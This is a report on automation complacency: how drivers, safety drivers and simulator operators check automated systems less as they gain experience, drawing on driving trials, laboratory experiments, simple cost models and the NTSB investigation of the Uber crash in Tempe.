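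The Volvo researchers did not stage any failures, so none of their figures shows whether a distracted driver would have missed one. They cite a more direct result from Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in which drivers using partial automation took up other tasks and then failed to recover from an unexpected failure, even though they had been told to watch for one.

### How Tesla drivers adapted to attention reminders

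IIHS and MIT also studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. This trial involved much more driving, with a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot engaged, or more than 850 per driver, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, Autopilot showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could clear the alert by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. Otherwise the alerts became louder and more insistent, and eventually Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of the feature for the rest of the trip.

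Drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned to respond sooner, and the average reminder was about half a second shorter after the first week.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) used video to examine what drivers did before, during and after the alerts. As the month went on, drivers spent more of this time looking away from the road and doing other things, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert stopped. They had learned how the reminders worked and fitted their other activities around them. A tester who counted only escalations would have missed this and concluded that supervision was improving quickly.

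The fall in escalations is based on far fewer events than the rise in reminders. Only 72 reminders escalated during the month, and 16 of these ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, so that person's behaviour could have noticeably changed the group's figures.

The reminders are also an imperfect measure of inattention. In about half of the alerts, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Some of the 26 per cent increase could therefore come from drivers holding the wheel more lightly. The video evidence is harder to explain this way, but it covers the periods around alerts, which may not be typical of the rest of the drive.

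Mueller and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that drivers might learn to watch the road with a better safeguard, because they changed their behaviour quickly in response to the alerts in the trial. But if an alert requires only a nudge of the wheel, drivers mostly learn to give it that nudge. In an operational test, a supervisor who acknowledges every prompt in week four may therefore be paying less attention than one who responded late to several in week one.

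### A trial with days without automation

A study in Utah is the main evidence against the idea that automation simply makes drivers steadily more distracted. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, lent 30 people partially automated cars of five different models, one each, for six to eight weeks of commuting. None of the drivers had used such a system before. The researchers encouraged them to use it on motorways as often as they felt comfortable.

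In an unusual design, drivers had to do without the automation on one randomly chosen control day each week. The researchers compared this day with another day in the same week that had similar weather. This let them observe manual driving both when drivers chose not to use the automation and when they were not allowed to.

The team also tried to keep the video coders from knowing which condition they were watching. Coders put painter's tape over the part of their monitors that showed whether the automation was on, then marked everything the driver did. They removed the tape only for a second viewing. The final dataset had 297 hours of video, including 124 hours of driving with automation, about four times as much as in the Volvo trial.

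Drivers used the automation for more than 70 per cent of the time, and this share did not change significantly over the weeks. They did other things at the wheel more often as they became familiar with the cars, but according to the AAA Foundation's summary of the project, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), this rise was not specific to driving with the automation on. The Foundation suggests that drivers may have grown more comfortable with multitasking in these particular cars. Cooper and colleagues found that listening to the radio was the only such activity that was more common with automation.

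Drivers were no sleepier with automation than on the control day, when they had to drive manually throughout. They did show more signs of sleepiness with automation than on stretches where they chose to drive manually, apparently because they turned the automation on when the road was already dull. Without the control day, this difference could have been mistaken for an effect of automation. The Volvo trial had only manual driving that people had chosen, so the same kind of bias could have affected its comparisons between Pilot Assist and manual driving.

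The Utah result is limited as evidence against complacency because the same people alternated between driving with and without automation. A driver who gets into the habit of texting while the car steers may also text on days without automation. Texting would then increase in both conditions, and comparing them would show no special effect of automation even if automation had started the habit. Ruling this out would require a second group who drove the same cars for eight weeks without ever using the automation.

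The two trials also used different definitions of distraction. The Boston researchers classed eating, drinking and grooming as visual-manual distractions, and these accounted for all of group B's increase. The Utah researchers classed eating and drinking as fidgeting, along with touching the face or hair. Fidgeting increased over the weeks, but again no more with automation than without. Their measure of other tasks covered texting, calls, the radio, navigation and video, so a driver who ate, drank and groomed more, as those in group B did, would hardly have affected it.

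### Warnings, workload and what drivers reported

One of the Utah results does resemble complacency in supervising the automation itself. Among drivers who received any warnings from the car, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Their rate ranged from about one every half-hour to nearly two a minute. Most of the cars gave them when the driver applied too little force to the steering wheel. Only one of the 30 participants drove a car that checked whether the driver's eyes were on the road.

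The increase matches the one in the Tesla trial, which is reassuring because the two teams worked separately and used different drivers. But it is ambiguous in the same way, since either a lighter grip or inattention can trigger the warning. It also can't be compared with manual driving, because the cars did not give these warnings when the automation was off.

The Utah researchers measured the drivers' mental workload before and after the weeks of commuting. Participants responded to a simple signal while driving, and slower responses indicated that the driving was taking up more of their attention. Before the commuting period, supervising the automation was more demanding than driving manually. Afterwards, the workload with automation had fallen on the easier stretch of motorway but not on the more difficult one.

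This fall in workload may mean that drivers were paying less attention to the road, as AAA Foundation interprets it. That would fit IDA's concern about supervisors with too little to do. It may also mean that drivers became more efficient, since someone who has learned where the system tends to struggle may need less effort to watch it equally well. The response task measures how much capacity driving takes up, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

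In surveys, the drivers described themselves as becoming more complacent with experience. They said they grew more comfortable using the automation without monitoring it closely, and they reported doing more unrelated things while it was on. The video did not show them doing more of these things with the automation on than with it off. The drivers may have been describing what they felt able to do, or they may have behaved better in a borrowed car with a camera under the mirror. Their trust in the automation did not seem to explain how attentively they drove, which conflicts with Bailey's finding in the flight simulator.

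The Utah trial also had video for 30 drivers in the second and third weeks, but for only 17 in the seventh and 12 in the eighth. It is therefore better evidence about the first month and a half than about the end of the second month.

### Drivers with more experience

Dunn and colleagues proposed in 2021 that drivers move from a learning phase to an integration phase. In the learning phase, they explore what the automation can do and are reluctant to take their attention off the road. By the integration phase, they trust it enough to take up other tasks. The idea came from comparing two studies, and Cooper and colleagues note that no single study had shown the same drivers moving from one phase to the other.

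The Volvo results for groups A and B look rather like this transition, although they come from very little driving. The Utah trial gave less support to the idea. Its drivers used the automation about as much in the first weeks as in the last, and after it disengaged, they did not turn it back on any sooner as they gained experience.

Researchers have also studied people who already have experience. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2016 on-road experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, in which drivers who had used adaptive cruise control before did more non-driving tasks under partial automation than drivers who had not. They also cite Morando and colleagues, who in 2021 observed much more hands-free driving in Teslas than the Volvo trial found, and interviews in which some Tesla owners described defeating the sensors to avoid responding to alerts.

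These comparisons include people with much longer experience than any four-week trial provides, but they can't show that experience changed their behavior. Someone who bought a car because it steers itself may have been more willing to look away from the road, even on the first day, than a volunteer who borrowed one. Differences between car models also make the effect of experience harder to isolate. The cleanest study would follow the same owners from delivery through their first year, with their manual driving as a baseline.

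Even recent experiments often cover only brief use. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which a partially automated vehicle failed, by design, to avoid some road users. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was too short to capture how people might adapt over days of exposure, and call for longer studies. They also warn that changes in drivers' habits can combine with changes in the automation to produce unforeseen behaviour. The Volvo trial had a mild version of this problem when two software updates arrived during the trial.

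## Why do operators check less with experience, and is that a mistake?

Operators check a reliable system less for several reasons, which take effect at very different speeds. Other tasks compete for their attention from the first minute, their attention declines within a single watch, and their trust can keep growing as long as nothing goes wrong. A test on the first day would reveal the first two effects but miss the slow growth of trust, so the right length for a burn-in depends on which effect matters most.

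If a system hardly ever fails, checking it less often may be a sensible use of operators' time rather than a mistake. Some researchers object to the word "complacency" partly for this reason.

### Tired attention and competing tasks

The vigilance decrement can begin within 20 minutes, and some of it may be unavoidable. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on attention research, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible.

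Psychologists disagree about why attention fails in a supervisor who has little to do. The researchers who ran the foggy-road simulations blamed overload, because their participants found the watching hard work. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, so an idle supervisor has less attention available when the system suddenly requires it. If capacity rises and falls with workload within a session, a burn-in would add little to this effect.

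Competing tasks also reduce checking quickly. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation, who were also steering and pumping fuel, neglected their gauges from early on. People juggling several tasks have to cut back somewhere, and they are likely to drop the checks that take the most effort first.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports something similar in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. In the study, 56 engineering students had to diagnose and repair faults while doing two smaller tasks. Most had a software aid that named the cause of each fault. They could check its diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. In the most automated version, the aid also carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

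As the session went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They still opened just over 90 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues regarded this as a gain in efficiency. The most complicated faults were the exception. Students could confirm these only by trying out control actions and watching the effects. Those with the most automated aid tended to skip these actions, which a tester who looked only at simple faults would have missed.

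### Trust and unpunished neglect

Trust usually takes longer to change. Each uneventful use gives an operator slightly more reason to depend on the system.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, checking less reinforces itself. An operator who trusts the system checks it less. Skipping a check saves effort and, because the system is reliable, almost never has a bad result, so the operator learns to skip the next one too. Manzey and colleagues compare this process to what other researchers call "learned carelessness". The more reliable the system is, the longer the process can continue before a failure interrupts it.

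Operators may start checking less after very little experience. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in May 2015. A track team had walked back from their work site while trains were still running, and nothing had happened. Apparently because of that one uneventful walk, they assumed they could walk back again after lunch without blocking the line. The case involved no automation, and people explaining a near miss may make their reasoning sound tidier than it was.

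Operators can start checking less without feeling self-satisfied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a simulation based on a network that learns from examples. It reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying the automation's reliability and occasionally returning control to the operator. Ordinary learning might therefore be enough to produce complacency, although a model can fit known results even if people learn differently.

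### How much good experience makes up for one failure?

A failure reduces trust much faster than good experience builds it. In a 1992 experiment that Manzey and colleagues cite, John Lee and Neville Moray found that even one fault could considerably reduce operators' trust in an automated system, and that trust recovered slowly.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated version of the life-support aid. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The students then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The longer version took about two hours.

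In the longer version, trust fell sharply after the early failure, and the aid needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. Even then, these students trusted the aid less than students who had not yet seen it fail.

The early failure had a smaller but longer-lasting effect on checking. Students who had seen it opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust recovered. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

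The gap in checking looks rather small to explain the gap in errors. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had opened everything, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Similarly, in the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught that error had spent longer on each reading that did not fit the diagnosis. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had therefore made every check a tester could have counted.

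The amount of good experience made no significant difference, which is the most awkward result for anyone planning a burn-in. If trust steadily reduces checking, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have done worse than students who had seen five. Among those without an early failure, three of 22 followed the wrong advice after 20 correct diagnoses, and six of 22 did after five. This difference is the opposite of what was predicted, though with such small numbers it could easily be chance. Checking also did not fall significantly from one half-hour to the next.

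Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects usually develop over months and years in real work, whereas an experiment has to compress them into a few hours. That is a fair defence, but it means their results are much stronger evidence for the effect of failures than for the slow growth of complacency.

### When is it sensible to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators should be judged against the best possible checking strategy, which will itself miss some failures. They also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". They wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted by Aerossurance.

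Experience may even bring operators closer to the best strategy. TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, summarises research from the 1980s on how people watch instruments. John Senders concluded that the nature of the signals determines how people monitor them, and Moray found that experienced observers were more sensitive to the signals' statistics. An operator who checks a gauge less often may have learned that it rarely moves.

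A simplified model gives an idea of how long the best interval between checks might be. Suppose an operator checks the system every T hours, and each check costs c because it takes time from other work. Checking then costs c/T per hour. Suppose also that the system fails λ times per hour on average, and that a failure costs L for every hour that nobody notices it. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours and costs LT/2. Multiplying this by the failure rate gives λLT/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is therefore:

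c/T + λLT/2

Frequent checks make the first term large, and infrequent checks make the second term large. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−c/T² + λL/2 = 0, which gives T = √(2c/(λL))

The table gives the results when a check costs 1 unit and an unnoticed failure costs 100 units per hour.

| Failure rate | Best interval between checks | Average delay before noticing | Failures noticed within ten minutes |
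|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 hours | 27 minutes | 13 minutes | 37% |
| 1 in 100 hours | 1.4 hours | 42 minutes | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4.5 hours | 2.2 hours | 4% |

Because of the square root, making failures 100 times rarer lengthens the best interval between checks only tenfold. But the last column shows that an operator who follows the best strategy for a system that fails once in 1,000 hours will notice only about 4 per cent of its failures within ten minutes. If the unit has to respond within ten minutes, this operator provides almost no protection, even though it would be unfair to call them complacent. Developers who had counted on 90 per cent detection would be as badly wrong as if the operator had been lazy.

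The formula assumes that losses build up steadily, which is more realistic for a leaking pipe than for an air-defence system. Suppose a failure does no harm if the operator notices it within ten minutes, but causes a fixed loss otherwise. Checking every ten minutes then catches every failure. At longer intervals, the share of failures caught is proportional to the number of checks, so each check prevents the same expected loss. The operator should therefore check every ten minutes if that loss outweighs the effort of a check, and never check if it doesn't.

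If a system fails once per 1,000 hours, an operator who checks it every ten minutes makes 6,000 checks per failure. If each check takes ten seconds, that is about 17 hours of attention, and the schedule is worthwhile if missing a failure is worse than losing that time. Firing a missile at a friendly aircraft surely is. The argument that infrequent checking is optimal is therefore weakest for systems whose failures are sudden and very harmful.

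Both versions also assume that every check works, but many of the students who followed the life-support aid's bad advice had looked at the right readings. They also assume that the operator, who does the work of checking, bears the whole loss, when in practice other people may bear most of it. In the first version, an operator who bears only a tenth of the loss would wait about three times as long between checks as the organisation would want.

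Operators would also struggle to find the best interval by trial and error. In the first version, doubling the interval raises the total cost by only 25 per cent, and most of that increase comes from rare failures that an operator may never experience.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a more detailed model of this kind to existing data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time. The paper treats this improvement as evidence that complacency did not cause their poor monitoring. However, the best strategy in its model does not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas the best interval in the formula above depends heavily on the failure rate. Whether an operator counts as complacent can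 therefore depend on the researcher's choice of model.

### What can operators learn from a system that hasn't failed?

The interval formula requires the failure rate, which operators have to estimate partly from experience. Another simplified model describes how a reasonable estimate would change with experience. Suppose the system has the same unknown chance p of failing at each task, and the operator initially considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior).

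The probability of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each possible value of p by this probability and taking the average gives:

∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The expected chance of failure at the next task is one in two before the operator has seen any tasks, one in ten after eight tasks without a failure, and one in 100 after 98.

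Suppose each task takes an hour and the costs are the same as before. If the operator uses this estimate as the failure rate, the best interval between checks is 12 minutes at the start, 1.4 hours after 98 tasks and 4.5 hours after 998. At 40 hours a week, the operator would complete 98 tasks in about two and a half weeks and 998 in about 25 weeks. A reasonable operator would therefore keep checking less and less often for half a year or more, as long as nothing failed. This gives some theoretical support to IDA's view that complacency takes time to develop, although the operator here is neither bored nor careless.

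In the model, one failure can also outweigh many successes. A failure after n successful tasks roughly doubles the estimated chance of failure, and it takes another n + 1 successful tasks to return the estimate to its previous value. Operators who lose much of their trust after a single fault are therefore not necessarily overreacting.

New operators don't expect a system to fail half the time. If they believe after training that it fails about once in 100 tasks, another 100 successful tasks might only halve their estimate, and their habits would change more slowly at first. The chance of failure is also constant in the model, but in practice a software update or an unfamiliar environment can change it, making a long run of successes a poor guide to the next task.

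The most serious omission is that operators can count only the failures they notice. An operator who notices a third of the failures will eventually estimate the failure rate at about a third of its true value and, by the interval formula, wait about 1.7 times too long between checks. The operator will then miss more failures, which lowers the estimate again. This loop is much the same as the one in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, and it can affect even operators who do the arithmetic correctly.

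### Is "complacency" just a label?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", by which they meant a popular explanation that lacks scientific content. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to explain. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, replacing the label "human error" with "complacency" still doesn't explain anything.

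Accident reports give this criticism some support. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" to be the most common factor, present in 75 per cent of cases. Such a common factor explains little about any single case, and Aerossurance acknowledges that investigators may have used it as a convenient label.

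Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose 2012 paper is discussed by Aerossurance, recommended asking how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate. This would distinguish an operator who doesn't know that the system can fail from one who knows and accepts the risk. Better information about failures would help the first operator but might not change what the second one does.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended trust, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you) against the charge that they are folk models. They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three concepts and argued that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can prove claims about them wrong.

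Complacency was not one of the three concepts they defended, so it has to pass the same tests on its own. It passes only when researchers measure operators' checking separately from the failures they miss. Accident investigators often can't do this, but Manzey and colleagues did by recording which readings each student opened. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports evidence against complacency, so it is also hard to argue that no evidence could count against it.

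The critics were not persuaded, and *The danger of losing situation awareness* describes Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model as circular because it links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness. Independent records of checking answer much of this objection, but not all of it, because more than half of the students who followed bad advice in the life-support experiments had opened every reading they needed. If researchers call those students complacent, they are again inferring a state of mind from an error.

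Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating variation in how people work as a defect, because they think systems function only when people adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee. They distinguish work as others imagine it from work as people actually do it. They also recall the irony, described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, that organisations automate a job because the machine can do it more reliably than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly.

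Hollnagel and Dekker's distinction supports IDA's case for testing experienced units, although they do not discuss burn-in periods, because newly trained operators are likely to work roughly as the procedure's writers imagined. Testers can also measure a unit's detection rate without deciding whether the operators, the designers or nobody is to blame for it.

### Bored operators and busy operators

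IDA is worried about supervisors with too little to do, but that worry is still hard to reconcile with the 1993 experiments, in which complacency almost vanished when monitoring was the only task. Jobs with too little to do certainly exist. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator drone pilot who described 90 per cent of the work as "sheer boredom".

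Researchers at MIT ran several experiments on jobs of this kind. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, had people supervise a group of simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. An automated planner helped run the mission, and Hart kept the level of automation high so that operators would get bored.

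Hart reports that operators spent most of their time distracted. Mkrtchyan and colleagues put the average at 44 per cent distracted and 34 per cent fully attentive, which makes distraction the most common state but less than half the time. Attention also declined by the hour. Yet low workload did not necessarily harm performance. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people with a moderate workload in an earlier study.

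More attentive operators still tended to perform better. The best performer was distracted 10 per cent of the time. The second-best was distracted about 45 per cent of the time but did almost as well by switching regularly between the vehicles and other activities.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to encourage this strategy with chimes that alternately sounded more and less often. Nine students each supervised four vehicles for two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. The required tasks would have kept them busy for only 2.1 per cent of the time, and they could use laptops, read and eat. The chimes did not improve performance overall, apparently because most of the students were already paying attention. They were distracted for an average of only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Hart's experiment. The students scored low on a test of how easily they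 became bored, which may explain part of this difference. A test with a small crew could give a misleading result if its members tolerated boredom unusually well.

Even these students became less attentive with experience. They were fully attentive for 58 per cent of the second session, down from about 70 per cent of the first. Several explained that they knew the interface better and could watch it less while still feeling that they were achieving the mission's objectives. Their scores did not differ significantly between the sessions, as one would expect from Moray and Inagaki's argument. But an experiment with nine people could have missed a real decline, and the scores measured how well students found and destroyed targets, not whether they would have noticed the planner failing.

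Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, tested how people responded when a quiet watch suddenly became busy. Thirty-six people monitored a simulated nuclear reactor for four hours. Each had to follow a written procedure to clear a single alarm, which went off after one and a half, two and a half or three and a half hours, depending on their group. 92 per cent succeeded when the alarm came at one and a half hours, 58 per cent at two and a half, and 33 per cent at three and a half.

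The last figure is not a fair comparison, because that group had at most half an hour left, while successful participants took 51 minutes on average. The middle group had an hour and a half, so the time limit may have affected some of its members too.

Participants spent 44 per cent of their time on something unrelated to the reactor, but how long they were distracted before the alarm did not reliably predict how well they dealt with it. However, the alarm alerted them to the fault, so they did not have to find it by checking. Thornburg and colleagues mainly measured whether people could take up an unfamiliar procedure after a long quiet period. A distracted operator may respond well enough to an alarm and still miss a failure that doesn't trigger one.

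Eight of the 18 participants who could use the internet, phones and books cleared the alarm, compared with 14 of the 18 without these distractions. However, people in the second group often turned their attention to other parts of the laboratory instead.

This behaviour suggests a way to reconcile boredom with the laboratory results. People with nothing else to do tend to find distractions, which then compete with the automation for their attention much as an assigned task would. Assigned tasks compete from the first minute, which would explain why participants in 1993 missed so many failures within an hour. Bored operators may take up distractions gradually, as they learn how rarely they need to step in. The eating and phone use in some of the four-week driving trials would fit this explanation, and so would the MIT students' second session. To test it properly, researchers would have to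 follow idle operators for weeks, with their phones within reach, and include failures that trigger no alarm.

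## What happened when self-driving test programmes relied on experienced safety drivers?

Companies that develop self-driving cars hire safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel while the car drives itself and take over when it makes a mistake. They may do this for months on the same routes, often with a camera pointed at them, whereas the trials with ordinary drivers lasted at most eight weeks. A safety driver's position is also closer to a soldier's than an ordinary driver's is, because supervising the system is the job.

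Recordings from these programmes could show how drivers' attention changes with experience, but companies seem to have published very little such data. Most of the public evidence comes from a short trial with Google employees and the investigation of one fatal crash. Developers also keep improving the software, so drivers gain experience while the system becomes more reliable, and either change could lead them to check less.

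### Google's trial with its own employees

In the autumn of 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the motorway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), these volunteers drove to the motorway and merged manually, then settled into a lane and switched on the automation. The trial therefore shows how quickly newcomers to partial driving automation can stop watching.

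The team told the volunteers that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention 100 per cent of the time. The volunteers signed forms promising to do so, and they knew that cameras would film them. They also had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do, according to *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues. Google warned that it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules, as Waymo's chief executive John Krafcik later recalled in a talk covered by Jalopnik in *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*.

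The cameras recorded one volunteer turning round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop so he could charge his phone. Krafcik also mentioned texting and putting on make-up. In a news report carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017), two former Google engineers said that other employees had climbed into the back seat, climbed out of an open window and kissed while the car was moving. Favaro and colleagues report that some participants slept at the wheel for extended periods, and that every participant was clearly inattentive at some point during the trial. Krafcik said the team stopped the trial after a few weeks because a driver had fallen asleep.

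Favaro and colleagues give one comparison in numbers. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66 per cent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, but in only 11 per cent of sessions shorter than 15 minutes. Longer sessions also give a driver more time to do something incautious, however, so some of this difference would appear even if attention never declined. If incidents happen at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one in a session of length t is:

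1 − e^(−rt)

A session would have to be about nine times as long, such as an hour and a half instead of ten minutes, for this chance to rise from 11 to 66 per cent. Few commutes last that long, so drivers probably did behave worse later in a session, unless the employees with the longest commutes were also the least careful.

Fatigue or a vigilance decrement could explain a decline within a session, and neither requires weeks of experience. Favaro and colleagues say the effects were evident within two weeks of continued use, but they don't give figures for each week or compare the volunteers with people driving manually. The size of the trial is also unclear. Jalopnik describes "a handful" of employees, while Fortune (2016) reports that 140 Google employees tested the cars, a figure that may include people outside the commuting trial.

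Even with these gaps, the trial suggests that complacency doesn't need months to develop. Some volunteers were badly neglecting the task within weeks, even though they had promised to watch the road and knew that someone might be watching them. A two-week burn-in might have revealed this.

The project team considered features that would keep drivers engaged enough to take over. Waymo cites a study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. The team decided instead to develop cars that would need no human intervention. Waymo says it also wanted to help people who cannot drive. The company had a commercial interest in presenting partial automation as a dead end, although the recordings alone seem a good enough reason for the decision.

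Developers that gave up on human supervision in the finished product still needed people during testing to catch the unfinished software's mistakes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

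The operator had worked for Uber for nine months. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which included practice with jaywalking pedestrians on a closed course, and the company had given her a performance reward. She had supervised the car on this 11.2-mile route 73 times. A lap took about 23.5 minutes on the night of the crash, so 73 runs at that pace would have taken about 29 hours. The NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

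During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Investigators concluded that her personal phone was there, and records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. She told them that the phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

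In the almost three minutes before the impact, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

The automation had detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting sharply to false alarms, and gave the operator no warning during that second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

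The operator could therefore have caught this failure in time only by watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's automation was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

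### From two operators to one

When the operator joined Uber, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber fitted a tablet that made events simpler to record, then combined the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator began training for the solo role on 25 October, just under five months before the crash.

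The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. A second person could have spotted the pedestrian, and their presence might also have reminded the driver of her responsibilities. The extra workload probably mattered less on this drive, because she did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes. She had chosen the task that competed with the road for her attention, which fits the suggestion that supervisors with little to do find their own distractions.

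### Nobody watched the recordings

Uber's test cars already had a camera facing the driver. Managers told investigators that they checked the videos at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had no disciplinary record.

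Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so Uber knew of the problem before the crash. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, but the 18 cases reveal little about how common phone use was, because the company kept records only of checks that found a violation. The 18 could have been caught among 20 operators checked or among 200.

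Uber's accident record would not have revealed much either. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it. In another, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which suggests the operator was paying attention. Only the last, in which a test car hit a bent bollard, looks much like a hazard the operator should have caught. A manager who judged the operators' attention by their accidents could easily have thought they were doing well.

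### How much can one crash show about complacency?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective ways to control it. Her behaviour meets the definition of complacency because she looked at the road less often than any reasonable standard for a safety driver would require, and this made her miss the pedestrian.

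The findings do not show that she became less attentive with experience. The gaze analysis covers only her last drive, and the NTSB's explanation draws on research about other people, including the 1993 flight simulation. She might have watched the road closely for months and gradually stopped, which would support IDA's case for a long burn-in. She might instead have started using her phone as soon as she was alone in the car, in which case working without a colleague mattered more than gaining experience. It is also possible that her behaviour that night was unusual for her.

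The driver took the phone out of her backpack and put it in the console about 15 minutes before setting off, so at least part of her distraction was planned rather than the result of her attention fading on the road. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, without incident, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. If earlier drives had gone the same way, she would have had many chances to learn that looking away had no consequences, but the evidence covers only one evening.

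The crash is also a biased sample of one. Investigators examined this operator because she had missed a pedestrian, so her attention was probably worse than that of a typical colleague. The 18 earlier violations suggest that other operators behaved as she did, but they don't show how many.

### How Waymo monitors its test drivers

After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It then returned to two operators per car and limited each to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, but gave no figures on whether operators became more attentive.

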